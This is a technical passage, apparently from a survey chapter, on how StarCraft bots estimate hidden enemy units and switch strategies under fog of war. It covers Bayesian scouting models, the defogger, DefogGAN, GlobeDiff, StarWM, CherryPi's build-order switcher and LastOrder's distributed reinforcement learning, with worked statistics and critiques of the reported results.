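The particle model covers only units that the bot has already seen, so it cannot estimate buildings that no scout has found. Bayesian models can, because what a player has built so far makes some later buildings more likely than others. *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011) computes a probability for each set of building types that the opponent might have. The model predicted four buildings ahead with an average distance of less than one from the true set, and three ahead when random noise affected 30 percent of the input.

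A scout's failure to find something is also evidence, but its strength depends on how well the scout looked. Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012) accounted for this in a model of the opening minutes, described in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*. They trained and tested it on 509 games between Protoss and Terran, from the Terran player's view.

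The model divides the game into 30-second steps. At each step, the Protoss player is in one of 30 hidden strategy states, which the training procedure discovers from the data without labels. The state determines how likely the player is to produce each type of unit or building:

- P(none) = 1 − ν
- P(k) = ν · Poisson(k − 1; λ), for k of 1 or more

Here ν is the chance of producing any, and λ is the average number produced beyond the first. This split suits buildings that unlock technology, since a player usually builds one or none. Each step adds new units to the running total and subtracts those that die.

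A second part of the model describes what a scout sees. Hostetler and colleagues measured scouting effort as the share of the opponent's main base and natural expansion (the usual site for a second base) that came into view during the step. For each type of unit, they learned how the chance of seeing it rises with scouting effort.

The model also accounted for buildings being clustered. If a player has two Gateways, the buildings that produce basic Protoss soldiers, and each has a 50 percent chance of being in view, a scout would miss both 25 percent of the time if their positions were independent. But players tend to put Gateways side by side, and with the learned correlation of 0.71, the chance of missing both rises to 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.25 = 43 percent. For the Nexus, the main building of a Protoss base, the correlation was almost zero, because players never put two close together.

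An invented example shows how effort affects the conclusion. A player thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a Zerg opponent has a Spire, the building that unlocks flying Mutalisks. A scout enters the base and sees no Spire. If d is the chance that the scout would have seen an existing Spire, Bayes' rule gives

P(Spire | none seen) = 0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

Assume that the Spire is equally likely to be anywhere in the base, so that d is simply the share of the base that the scout saw:

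| Share of the base seen | Chance of a Spire after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

If a scout has seen only one corner of the enemy base and found no Spire, the player's plan should hardly change, but a Spire is unlikely if the scout has seen nearly the whole base. A bot that treats unseen buildings as absent would set the probability of a Spire to zero in both cases.

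Scouts often miss important buildings. In Hostetler and colleagues' data, the chance of scouting an existing Robotics Facility was 0.37. For the Robotics Support Bay, which unlocks a siege unit called the Reaver, it was 0.18. If an agent initially puts the probability that each building exists at 30 percent, a failed search lowers it only to 21 percent for the Robotics Facility and 26 percent for the Support Bay.

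The measure of effort is flawed because it records how much of the base a scout saw in each step, but not which part, and the model treats each step as an independent look. Suppose a scout stays in the same fifth of the base for four steps. With d = 0.2 each time, the belief in a Spire falls from 30 to 15 percent, although the last three looks covered no new ground and could rule out only a Spire built there since the first look.

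Hostetler and colleagues again used a particle filter to update these quantities during a game, but here each particle is a possible history of strategy states. Given one such history, the counts of the different unit types are independent, so the program can compute their probabilities exactly instead of sampling them.

The simple baseline was the average number of units of each type at each point in the game, adjusted once a scout had seen that type. Scouting peaked between roughly 2.5 and 4.5 minutes. From the start of scouting, the model had lower errors than the baseline for the two main types of Protoss soldier. The baseline was better for workers through most of the opening, because nearly everyone builds them at the same rate and the average is therefore a good estimate. It was also better for Gateways towards the end of the opening. The model has no clock, so it cannot learn that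 players usually add Gateways at particular times, and it sometimes predicted units earlier than the rules allow.

One game shows how the model's predictions tracked a hidden plan. The Protoss player was preparing to fly a Reaver behind the Terran player's lines to kill workers. At about three minutes, the Terran scout saw a Robotics Facility, which fits both this attack and the standard opening, and the model gave more weight to the standard opening. At about five minutes, a second scout found the Support Bay, and the predicted chance of a Reaver rose sharply, one step before the player built it. Hostetler and colleagues chose this game partly because the scouting was unusually effective. They did not connect the model to a bot, so the experiments measure its accuracy but not its effect on winning.

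### Recorded games as training data

A network that learns to fill in a whole map needs far more examples than 509 openings. *STARDATA* supplied 65,646 games between humans, almost ten times as many as the largest earlier collections.

A Brood War replay file contains only the players' commands. To recover the positions of the units, a program has to run the commands through the game engine, and a different version of the game can produce a different result. A player may then lose a battle they won in the original game and spend the rest of the replay giving orders to dead units. To avoid such errors, the dataset excludes games from before the release of version 1.16 in November 2008 and games with suspiciously low spending in the second half (less than 70 percent of the resources collected). The spending filter also removes games in which players were testing something and not trying to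 win.

They ran the remaining games and saved the full state every third frame, about eight times a second. The compressed data takes up 365 gigabytes, compared with 5.5 for the original replays. The standard split has 59,060 games for training, 3,289 for development and 3,297 for testing.

The coverage is uneven. There are 18,016 games of Protoss against Zerg but only 2,550 between two Terrans. Fighting Spirit, one of 524 maps, accounts for 30 percent of the games. Some maps in the test set may be missing from the training set, which the creators accepted because they wanted models to cope with unfamiliar maps. Player names are unreliable, so researchers cannot ensure that no player appears in both the training and test games.

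### The defogger

Synnaeve and colleagues used these games in 2018 to train a "defogger", a neural network that takes a player's partial observations and estimates where all units are now or will be some seconds later. The hidden units serve only as the correct answers during training and are never part of the network's input.

The input is the number of units of each type that the player can currently see in each square of a coarse grid. These counts leave out exact positions, health and orders, but keep what matters most for strategy, such as how many tanks are near which base.

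The strongest version processes the grid in three stages. A convolutional encoder, which applies the same small filters across the map, picks out local patterns such as a group of soldiers next to a bunker. LSTM layers combine these patterns with information from earlier frames. A decoder then turns the result into predictions about the map.

The predictions come from two output heads, which are final layers that share the rest of the network. One head classifies whether a type of unit is present, and the other estimates how many units of each type are in each square. The second head is trained with the Huber loss, which is usually e²/2 when the error e is at most 1 in absolute value and |e| − ½ when it is larger. Large errors therefore count for less than under a squared loss, so one unexpected group of 30 Zerglings does not dominate the training.

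Synnaeve and colleagues compared the networks with rules that a bot programmer could write in an afternoon:

- Copy the current view and predict nothing in the fog.
- Keep each hidden unit at its last seen position, as many bots do.
- Remember every sighting and never remove one, which finds as many units as memory can at the price of many false alarms.
- Add the game's building requirements to this memory. If a scout has seen a Mutalisk, the opponent must have built a Spire.

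The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted units that are really there) and recall (the share of real units that the model predicts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the fine grid, when models predicted five seconds ahead and only hidden units counted, the best baseline scored 0.27 and the convolutional-LSTM model scored 0.47. This is a large improvement on a hard task, since a prediction must give both the right unit type and the right square. But the estimate is still rough. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.47 would mean that more than half of the model's predicted entries were wrong and that it missed more than half of the real ones.

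### Full games with true and estimated vision

Synnaeve and colleagues then put the defogger into a strong rule-based Zerg bot and played full games against other bots. They changed only the enemy unit counts that the bot's rules used. Depending on the setting, the new counts affected tactics (such as whether to attack or retreat), build choices (which units and buildings to make), or both. For comparison, the bot also played with the true counts for the whole map.

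Each setting had 1,820 games. The unchanged bot won 61 percent, which has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,820), or 1.1 percentage points. The table adds an approximate 95 percent interval for each difference from the unchanged bot.

| Enemy unit counts | Used for | Games won | Difference from unchanged bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, whole map | Tactics | 57% | −4 ± 3.2 |
| True, whole map | Build choices | 66% | +5 ± 3.1 |
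| True, whole map | Both | 72% | +11 ± 3.0 |
| Defogger, five seconds ahead | Tactics | 61% | 0 ± 3.2 |
| Defogger, five seconds ahead | Build choices | 66% | +5 ± 3.1 |
| Defogger, five seconds ahead | Both | 61% | 0 ± 3.2 |

Sampling error would not readily explain the gain from using the defogger for build choices, even allowing for the six comparisons. The loss from using true counts for tactics is less certain because the published percentages are whole numbers, so a difference of four points could really be close to three, which would fall inside the interval. These intervals also apply only to the bots and maps in the test, and more games against the same opponents would not show how the method performs against new ones.

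The rough estimates worked as well as the true game state for build choices. These choices depend mostly on what the opponent has in total, so estimating that a tank is in the wrong square does little harm. Production is also slow, so if the estimate is too high at one moment and too low a few seconds later, the errors partly cancel out before the bot has finished many units.

Estimation errors do more harm in tactics than in build choices. According to Synnaeve and colleagues, the defogger alternated between underestimating and overestimating the enemy, which made the army advance and retreat repeatedly. Suppose the bot attacks whenever its own army is stronger than the estimate. It has 20 units and faces 20, but the estimates run 17, 23, 17, 23. The army sets out, turns back under fire and sets out again, losing units each time without fighting a full battle. The bot's win rate was five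 points lower when it used the defogger for both tactics and build choices than when it used it for build choices alone. A rule that made the army stick to a decision for a while might have kept the gain, but that would have meant changing the bot.

This explanation can't account for the 57 percent, because the true counts contain no estimation errors. That result probably arose because the programmers had tuned the rules for play under fog. A bot that usually sees about half of the enemy's army might do best by attacking only when it outnumbers the visible enemies two to one. If it can see the whole army, the same rule makes it wait until it is twice as strong as it needs to be, so it misses good chances to attack.

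More information cannot hurt a player who uses it optimally against opponents that don't react to it, since the player could always ignore it. The drop to 57 percent, if real, therefore points to a fault in the rules. The 72 percent win rate came from one set of rules that nobody had adjusted to full vision. A bot designed for full vision could win more, so 72 percent is not an upper limit on the value of information.

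If the effects of the two uses of true counts were additive, the bot should have won about 61 − 4 + 5 = 62 percent of its games with both, but it won 72 percent. The ten-point difference is more than four standard errors. Perhaps a bot with well-chosen units is stronger than the enemy more often, so cautious tactics hurt it less, but the win rates alone cannot confirm this.

EISBot's 2011 results suggested that full vision does not necessarily help a bot written for the fog, but with only 36 games per version, the effect was hard to distinguish from noise. The 1,820-game test is stronger evidence. In that test, the same predictions helped one part of the bot but not another, so a state estimator's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness.

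### How much of the score is memory

The accuracy figures for later estimators depend strongly on what researchers count. *Clear the Fog* (2018) trained a convolutional encoder-decoder without recurrent memory to restore a complete map on a grid of 32 × 32 squares with 66 layers. In *DefogGAN*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2020) compared a network of this kind with a new one on the 7th to the 17th minute of over 33,000 professional Brood War replays.

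DefogGAN is a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator takes a fogged map and produces a complete one, while the discriminator learns to tell produced maps from real ones. The generator learns to produce maps that are harder to tell from real ones and that match the true unit counts. Training compares these counts first on the fine grid and then on coarser ones, down to a single total for the whole map, so the generator can get credit for the right number of units in slightly wrong places.

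The network's input includes everything the player has seen so far, added up on the grid, and this replaces an LSTM. Direct connections pass these observations to the output, so the network only has to learn what is missing.

| Method | Squared error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of everything seen | 0.00370 | 0.937 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| Plain encoder-decoder | 0.00311 | 0.933 | 0.538 | 0.682 |
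| DefogGAN | 0.00208 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.856 |

DefogGAN cut the squared error by 44 percent compared with memory, but its F1 score is barely higher because it finds few of the occupied entries that memory misses. An average map has 141 occupied entries, where an entry is one type of unit in one square. The player can currently see 82 of them, partly because the count includes the player's own units. Memory raises the number to 109 but adds seven false entries where a unit has since moved. This leaves about 31 for a network to discover. DefogGAN's recall and precision imply that it found roughly four of the 31 and added three or four more false entries. Its main advantage over memory is in estimating how many units are in a square.

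These scores are not comparable with the defogger's 0.47, which excludes everything the player can see. The plain encoder-decoder had a lower F1 score than memory, apparently because it lost visible units while compressing and rebuilding the map. When Jeong and colleagues removed the direct connections from DefogGAN, its F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.516.

The paper claims that DefogGAN predicts enemy units as accurately as professional players do, but its accuracy tables compare it only with other programs. The paper also reports no tests in full games, so it is unknown whether the better counts would help a bot choose units or cause the same wavering in its army.

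### An average army or a possible one

The defogger and DefogGAN return a single estimate for each input, whereas a belief assigns probabilities to many states. A conference reviewer called Synnaeve and colleagues' defogger a "starting point" and asked whether it could produce a distribution.

A bot with a single estimate can make a different decision from one with a full distribution. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that five tanks stand behind a hill and a 70 percent chance that there are none. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 1.5 tanks. With the Huber loss it is 0.43. A bot that can beat two tanks would attack on either estimate, and would run into five tanks in 30 percent of cases. A distribution would let it weigh that risk or send a scout first.

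In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to try to generate possible states, instead of averages, for the SMAC battles in StarCraft II. During training, GlobeDiff adds random noise to the true state of the battle in steps and learns to remove it, given what an agent has observed. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a complete state remains. A further random input lets the same observation lead to different states, so in the tank example the model should output five tanks about 30 percent of the time and none otherwise.

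A sampled state is plausible but can still be wrong. In the same example, the average has an expected squared error of 5.25, while even a perfect sampler has 10.5, because it picks the wrong case 42 percent of the time. The average therefore scores better on squared error even where a sample would be more useful. GlobeDiff's agents act on one sampled state at a time, so they do not weigh the possibilities against each other, as a planner could by drawing many samples.

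Yang and colleagues found that cutting each agent's sight range from 9 to 3 in SMACv2 lowered a standard algorithm's win rate by only 0.03. This agrees with the earlier evidence that SMAC and SMACv2 hide little information that agents need. The researchers therefore made the task harder by removing enemy types and health from the observations, and GlobeDiff then won more often than the other methods on most maps.

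In the modified SMACv2, GlobeDiff's input combines all the agents' observations, and much of what it restores is the type and health of enemies already in view. This is a narrower problem than estimating a Brood War opponent's hidden army.

### Predicting the player's next view

A bot can also ask what will happen if it takes a certain action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, point out that the defogger cannot answer this, because its predictions depend only on past observations. Their StarWM is a world model, a learned simulator that takes the current observation and a planned series of actions and predicts the observation five seconds later:

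P(oₜ₊₅ | oₜ, planned actions)

StarWM is a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 50,000 StarCraft II situations written out as text. The situations come from games on one map between a scripted Terran bot and the built-in AI, also playing Terran.

Zhang and colleagues compared StarWM's predictions with a baseline that copies the current observation and so assumes that nothing changes. One measure matches predicted units with real ones and adds up the distances between them, plus a penalty for each unmatched unit, so lower values are better. For the player's own side, StarWM scored 3.46 and the copy 8.37. For the enemy side, the copy did better, scoring 16.13 to StarWM's 18.09.

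What the player will see of the enemy five seconds ahead is harder to predict because it depends on units in the fog and on the opponent's decisions, while the player's own side mostly follows from the rules and the planned actions. Giving StarWM two earlier observations as well improved its enemy predictions slightly, but predicting the enemy remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer memory and an explicit model of beliefs as the next step.

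StarWM still helped in play. A larger language model proposed an action, StarWM predicted the result, and the larger model then kept or revised its choice. The game paused while the models ran. The agent played 20 games with StarWM and 20 without it at each of three difficulty levels of the built-in AI. It won 50, 40 and 50 percent of games with StarWM, and 20, 25 and 20 percent without it. Twenty games are too few to establish the gain at any one level, but across all three the agent won 28 of 60 games with StarWM and 13 of 60 without it, a difference unlikely to be luck.

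Much of the benefit seems to have come from better management of the agent's own economy. With StarWM, the agent hit the limit on its army size less often and spent more of the resources it collected. Part of this improvement came from reviewing the proposed action, even without simulation. In a test with a smaller language model at the highest of the three levels, adding only that review cut the share of time at the limit from 59 to 9 percent but raised the win rate only from 0 to 5 percent. Adding StarWM's predictions as well raised the win rate to 20 percent, or four of 20 games.

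## How CherryPi learned to switch strategy on partial information

A bot can also learn from its own wins and losses which signs of a hidden plan matter, without separately estimating the enemy's army. Facebook AI Research tried this in 2018 with CherryPi, its Zerg bot. Mella, Gehring and colleagues explain in *CherryPi Survey* that the team began with small battles but found that these involve almost no hidden information and need little strategic reasoning, so it moved on to full games.

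The 2017 version of CherryPi had five to seven strategies for each opposing faction and chose among them based on their results in earlier games. It won 69 percent of its games in that year's AIIDE contest and came sixth, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook's CherryPi suffered defeat in 'StarCraft'*. Mella and colleagues thought its weakest point was having too many strategies, because it took a long time to learn which one suited each situation.

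In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues trained a neural network to change CherryPi's build order mid-game based on what the bot had seen so far.

### Switching between written plans

CherryPi had 25 build orders, each a set of hand-written rules for which units to make, when to take new bases and whether the army should attack. The rules react to the game, so CherryPi could play a whole game with any one build order. Some build orders produce a large army of weak units early, while others invest in buildings and upgrades for a stronger army later. The best choice depends on what the opponent is doing.

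The build orders are specialised by the opponent's faction, which makes 42 actions in total. The program ignores those meant for other factions, leaving an average of 14.

TorchCraftAI's *Core Abstractions*, a guide to the code Facebook later released, describes how the bot carries out a choice of build order. A strategy module posts the build order's name, which is the only part the network chooses. Other modules then work out which units and buildings to make, pick a site for each building and give the orders.

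Every five seconds of game time, the network receives a summary of the game. It contains the number of units of each type on both sides, CherryPi's resources and upgrades, the time, the map, the opponent's faction and the current build order. It has no positions, so an enemy army at CherryPi's gates looks the same as one at home. An LSTM with 2,048 cells combines the summary with earlier ones, and a final layer gives one number x for each action. A sigmoid function turns x into a value between 0 and 1:

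Q(o, a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the estimated chance of winning if CherryPi switches to build order a after observing o. The estimates for different build orders don't have to add up to 1, because more than one of them could lead to a win.

CherryPi switches to the plan with the highest value only if that value exceeds the current plan's by at least 0.01. For example, it keeps a plan valued at 0.620 when the best alternative is valued at 0.625. The margin helps prevent the kind of wavering that the defogger's estimates caused in army tactics.

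CherryPi normally does not use the network to switch strategy in the first six minutes, because at the start it has no information about the opponent except the faction, and the opening needs time to take effect. CherryPi can switch earlier if it detects a very early attack.

*Build Order Switch Retraining Has Arrived* (Gehring, 2018) describes a game against Locutus, a strong Protoss bot. CherryPi opened with a plan that favoured its economy, saw no early attack and kept the plan past the six-minute mark. Shortly before the eighth minute, it switched to a build order that produced many Zerglings, just as enemy Zealots were arriving at its second base. The Zealots did serious damage, but CherryPi survived and later won.

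### One decision for each result

Gehring and colleagues collected their data in a way that avoided most of the credit assignment problem. CherryPi started each training game with one build order and switched to another at random, on average every 8, 10 or 13 minutes. This produced 2.8 million games with 3.3 million switches, or about 1.2 per game.

The researchers trained the Q-values only at the points when CherryPi switched strategy, with the final win or loss as the target. Some games had several switches and others none, but typically the researchers could attribute the whole result to one decision. They needed no discounting or intermediate rewards. Hand-written rules determined the remaining decisions, such as when to build each worker.

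Randomness also made the comparison between plans fair, because a switch was equally likely whether CherryPi was ahead or behind. If CherryPi had switched to expensive late-game units only when it was already ahead, those units would have appeared in many won games, and a learner could easily have given them credit for the lead.

The data averages about 79,000 switches for each of the 42 actions. That would be ample for comparing fixed openings, but the network has to learn how the value of each plan varies with the situation. If 50 kinds of situation mattered and were equally common, each action would have about 1,600 examples of each kind, enough to estimate a win rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. If the average game lasted ten minutes, playing all 2.8 million games at normal speed on one machine would take 53 years.

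These first Q-values are biased because CherryPi changed plans only at random after the switch. For example, a hypothetical plan that builds up the economy might win 45 percent of games if the bot keeps it to the end, but 65 percent if the bot changes to an army plan at the right moment. Q-values learned from the random games would underestimate this plan for a bot that can change at the right moment.

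In a second stage of training, CherryPi chose build orders by their Q-values but made one random switch in each game. It kept the new build order for 2 to 13 minutes, then went back to following the Q-values, so the win or loss also reflected corrections made after the random switch. This stage was short, with 2,500 updates of 64 games each, compared with four passes through 2.8 million games in the first stage.

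### What the learner could not choose

With this method, the network chooses only among build orders that people wrote. If all of them lose to an opponent, it can only pick the least bad one. It cannot create a new mix of units or launch a build order's attack 30 seconds earlier.

In a POMDP, an agent may give up something now to get information it will need later. CherryPi's network could use scouting information but had no direct way to get more, because none of its 42 actions was an order to scout. However, a plan that attacked would also reveal more of the map.

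CherryPi used the switcher at the 2018 AIIDE contest and came second. The winner was SAIDA, a Terran bot from Samsung whose programmers had hand-coded its responses to the opponent's approach, as MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* reports. In Facebook's tests, CherryPi won only 17 percent of its games against the contest version of SAIDA. After the contest, the team added an opening and retrained the network for longer against newer bots. Gehring reports that the win rate against a later version of SAIDA rose to between 55 and 60 percent.

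It is unclear how much of that gain came from learning, because the human-written opening, the longer training, the new training opponents and the version of SAIDA all changed at the same time. The training opponents also seem to have included SAIDA. If so, the result does not show how well the network performs against a bot it did not train against.

In one of its losses to SAIDA, CherryPi made a reasonable switch too late. It changed plans early in response to Vultures, which are fast Terran vehicles, and held off the first large attack at about ten minutes. It then relied too heavily on Zerglings. At around 14:30 it switched to a plan designed against Terran vehicles, but SAIDA's army left its base about a minute and a half later, and CherryPi eventually lost. A new build order changes only what the bot makes from then on, so its army stays the same until new units arrive.

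### Hand-written memory and a second training task

Gehring and colleagues tested two ways of helping the network deal with the fog of war. One was to change how its input counted enemy units. The "visible" version counted only the units in view at that moment. The "memory" version used hand-written rules to count every enemy unit seen since the start of the game, except those that CherryPi had seen die.

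Suppose a scout sees three tanks and is then killed. The visible count drops to zero, while the memory count stays at three. With visible counts as input, the LSTM has to learn to retain the count of three. Counts alone don't always determine the total, because if the network receives three tanks, then none, then three again, the opponent could have three tanks or six. Rules that track individual units can avoid counting the same tank twice.

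The other aid was the second training task, an auxiliary task. A separate branch of the network used the LSTM's output to predict how many units of each type the opponent actually had. During training, BWAPI's complete-map switch supplied the correct counts. The network's input still contained only what CherryPi had observed, and CherryPi did not use the predictions to choose a build order. The task was meant to make the LSTM keep information about the hidden army that might also help it judge build orders.

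This adds much more frequent feedback. A 12-minute game contains 144 summaries, each with a correct count for every unit type, while the same game supplies only one or two targets for the Q-values. The total loss was

L = L_win + 10 · L_units

where L_win measures the error in the predicted result and L_units the error in the unit counts. Gehring and colleagues found little difference between weights of 5, 10 and 20, but the win predictions were worse with 1 or 100. Training could also link a prediction to events up to 512 steps earlier, about 43 minutes, so an early scouting report was not out of reach.

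Unlike the defogger's estimates, which went into hand-written rules, CherryPi's only shaped the network's internal memory.

### Results against familiar and held-out bots

CherryPi trained against more than 50 public bots and variants. For testing, Gehring and colleagues held out one version each of two Protoss bots, Locutus and McRave. CherryPi played three games for each combination of opponent, map and starting build order, and neither side could learn between games. The control version kept its starting build order throughout each game. The table gives the percentage of games won, followed by the standard deviation.

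| Enemy unit counts | Auxiliary task | Training bots | Locutus | McRave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no switching | – | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 38.7 ± 3.6 | 55.6 ± 3.2 |
| Visible | No | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 3.1 | 70.6 ± 4.8 |
| Visible | Yes | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 6.5 | 72.3 ± 6.3 |
| Memory | No | 88.6 ± <0.1 | 58.7 ± 3.1 | 69.3 ± 7.7 |
| Memory | Yes | 88.8 ± 0.4 | 60.0 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 3.9 |

Switching helped in every version and against every group of opponents. The smallest gain against Locutus was 19 points. Switching gained more points against the held-out bots than the 8.5 to 9.5 it gained against the training bots, because the control lost to the held-out bots more often. It removed 41 to 46 percent of the control's losses against the training bots and 31 to 40 percent against the held-out bots, so most but not all of the benefit carried over.

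The held-out bots were versions of Locutus and McRave, and the paper's list of opponents also includes other versions of both. The test therefore mostly measures how well CherryPi copes with updates to familiar bots. This is useful because programmers update their bots before every contest, but it doesn't show how the network would do against an unrelated bot, or against a Terran or Zerg bot it had never met.

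The control is also weaker than a well-prepared bot without switching, because its average covers every starting build order, including poor choices against a given opponent. In a long series, a bot can learn which opening works and keep using it. Some of the gain from switching may therefore come from recovering after bad openings. A comparison with the best fixed build order for each opponent would show how much switching adds when the opening is already well chosen.

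The standard deviations measure variation between three sets of test games, so they do not show how much the results would vary if Gehring and colleagues retrained the network from scratch.

### How much memory the network needed

The four trained versions cover every combination of the two aids. The table below therefore shows the effect of each aid in percentage points, averaged over both settings of the other, with standard errors calculated from the published spreads.

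| Change | Training bots | Locutus | McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory counts instead of visible ones | +0.9 ± 0.2 | −1.4 ± 2.4 | −0.6 ± 3.4 |
| Adding the auxiliary task | +0.2 ± 0.2 | −2.2 ± 2.4 | +2.5 ± 3.4 |

Hand-written memory brought a small gain against the training bots. The paper calls it remarkable that the gain did not transfer to the held-out bots. But the errors there are two to three points, too large to detect a true gain of one point, so the data don't show whether the gain transferred.

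The auxiliary task reduced the error of the Q-values during the first stage of training. More accurate values lead to more wins only if they change which plan has the highest value. If two plans would really win 70 and 50 percent of the time, a network that estimates 60 and 52 percent makes the same choice as one that estimates 69 and 51. The researchers also measured the prediction errors before the second stage of training and the win rates after it, and the second stage may have closed some of the gap between networks trained with and without the auxiliary task.

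These results may mean that fog hardly matters for choosing a build order. Alternatively, fog may matter a good deal, but the LSTM already retained enough from earlier observations that the two aids mostly supplied information it already had.

In two sample games against the held-out bots, the auxiliary branch predicted the enemy's unit counts closely, although CherryPi could see only part of the enemy's army. An LSTM can therefore hold a fairly good estimate of the hidden army. But this network was trained to make that estimate, and one trained only on wins and losses may retain much less information about the army. Researchers could check by freezing such a network and training a small extra branch to predict the enemy's unit counts from its memory.

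A more direct test would remove the LSTM. If a network without memory did badly with visible counts but well with memory counts, that would support the rival reading. TorchCraftAI's *cherrypi::bos Namespace Reference* documents two networks without memory in the released code, but the paper reports win rates only for the LSTM. The paper also has no version that received the true enemy counts during play, which would have shown how much the bot could gain from complete information. In the defogger experiments, true counts improved the rule-based bot's build choices, so the hidden information probably has some value for this kind of decision.

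Much of the gain from switching may also have had nothing to do with the enemy's units. The network received the time, the map, the opponent's faction and the state of CherryPi's own economy. If many openings become weak after ten minutes, a network could win more games by moving to a late-game plan at that point, whatever the opponent was doing. In the StarCraft II battles, policies that observed little beyond the time step had won surprisingly often. A similar control here, using a switcher without the enemy unit counts, would separate the value of changing plans from the value of responding to the opponent. Without it, the win rates are good evidence that learned switching works, but much weaker evidence that it works by inferring what the fog hides.

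## How LastOrder learned from the result of whole games

LastOrder is a Zerg bot from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. Sijia Xu and colleagues describe it in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (2018) and name fog of war and sparse reward as their two main problems. LastOrder's network picks individual units, buildings, upgrades and attacks throughout the game, which makes credit assignment much harder than it was for CherryPi's network, which picked a new build order about once a game.

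Xu had already written a scripted Zerg bot, which came third in the 2015 contest at the CIG conference, according to StarCraft AI's page *Overkill*. LastOrder's code still contains that bot's opening choices but no longer uses the old method of learning which one to play.

### Macro actions over scripted micro

The network chooses among 54 macro actions, such as producing a type of unit, starting an upgrade or launching an attack. *LastOrder and its macro model*, a blog post about the bot's design and released code, explains that the network returns one action at a time. Hand-written code checks whether the action is possible and passes it to the part of the bot that carries it out. Scripts also control the units in battle.

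This gives LastOrder more freedom than CherryPi had, because it can put together a build order that nobody wrote. That freedom also makes learning harder. A game with 120 choices among 54 actions has 54^120, or about 10^208, possible sequences. Many actions are unavailable at any moment, which reduces the number, but most of the remaining sequences still produce a base that barely works.

The Q-values also depend on the scripts. If the scripts handle Mutalisks badly, the network should learn to avoid Mutalisks, even when a good human player would win with them.

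The network's many input features cover the economy and upgrades, both sides' combat units and fixed defences, the units each side has lost, and the current attack. They also include enemy buildings that LastOrder saw earlier but can no longer see. This memory is fairly reliable because most buildings never move.

A single LSTM layer adds a learned memory that updates once every ten seconds of game time, so a 20-minute game takes 120 steps instead of 28,800. The LSTM therefore has to retain an early scouting report through far fewer updates. Discounting also reduces the weight of the final result less. With γ = 0.99, that weight is still 0.30 at the first step.

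### Hundreds of games at once

Xu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 machines, which ran 500 games in parallel. They used Ape-X DQN, a method that Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, developed for Atari video games. Ape-X divides the work between many actors and one learner:

1. Each actor plays its own games with a recent copy of the network.
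2. It stores its experience in a shared replay memory, with a priority for each step.
3. The learner draws steps from the memory, favouring those with high priority, and adjusts the network.
4. The actors regularly copy the updated network.

The priority of a step is the size of the error in its Q-value. In the Atari version, the chance of drawing a step is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6, so a step with ten times the error comes up about four times as often. In a game with one final reward, the largest errors should at first be near the end, where the result differs from the network's prediction. As the network learns to predict the result from late positions, the largest errors should move to earlier parts of the game.

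LastOrder's replay memory has a separate part for each opponent. In a single shared memory, one unpredictable opponent can take up much of the training. With 28 opponents and equal amounts of data, each would supply 3.6 percent of the samples, but if the errors against one were ten times as large as against the others, its share would rise to about 13 percent. Separating the memory lets the designers control how much the network learns from each opponent.

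The learner compares each Q-value with a multi-step target:

G = rₜ₊₁ + γ · rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ · Q⁻(oₜ₊ₙ, a*)

The r terms are the rewards over the next n steps, and the last term estimates the value of the situation after those steps. The current network picks the best action there, a*, and an older copy, Q⁻, estimates its value. Using two networks reduces the tendency to pick an action just because its value is overestimated.

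In LastOrder's games, every reward r is zero until the end. The result therefore affects the last n steps first and spreads backwards through later updates. With n = 3, the value Horgan and colleagues used for Atari, the result would need at least 40 rounds of updates to reach the first of 120 steps, compared with 120 rounds for n = 1. The network also generalises between similar situations, which can speed up this process or spread errors. CherryPi avoided this delay by using the final result directly as the target for each switch.

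Multi-step targets can also undervalue a good choice, because a random blunder by the actor soon afterwards lowers the target for that choice. Horgan and colleagues did not correct for this and acknowledged that it could, in theory, harm the estimates.

### How much each actor explores

With probability ε, an actor takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. LastOrder used the Atari settings, in which actor i of N, counting from 0, has a fixed probability of

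εᵢ = 0.4^(1 + 7i / (N − 1))

The first actor takes a random action with probability 0.4, and the last actor does so with probability 0.4^8, or about 0.0007.

| Actor | Chance of a random action | Random actions in a game with 120 choices |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 48 |
| Middle | 0.016 | 2 |
| Last | 0.0007 | 0.08 |

An actor that makes 48 random choices rarely keeps a working economy for long, so the learner gets little information from it about good late-game play. It does try many unusual openings. The last actor makes a random choice in only about one game in 13, so it can play far into a game with the best policy so far, but it almost never finds anything new. The middle actor changes one or two choices in an otherwise sensible game, which makes their effect easier to see.

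The Atari experiments suggest that running more games in parallel does more than speed up training. Horgan and colleagues increased the number of actors from 8 to 256 while the learner made the same number of updates, and the scores kept improving. They also tried 32 actors with each step copied into the memory eight times. This replaced old data as quickly as 256 actors did, but the scores were worse, so the variety of experience seems to have mattered.

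With 360 actors, Ape-X reached a median score of 434 percent of the human level across 57 Atari games. Rainbow, the best earlier single-machine method in the comparison that used the same settings for every game, reached 223 percent. But Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames, compared with 200 million for Rainbow.

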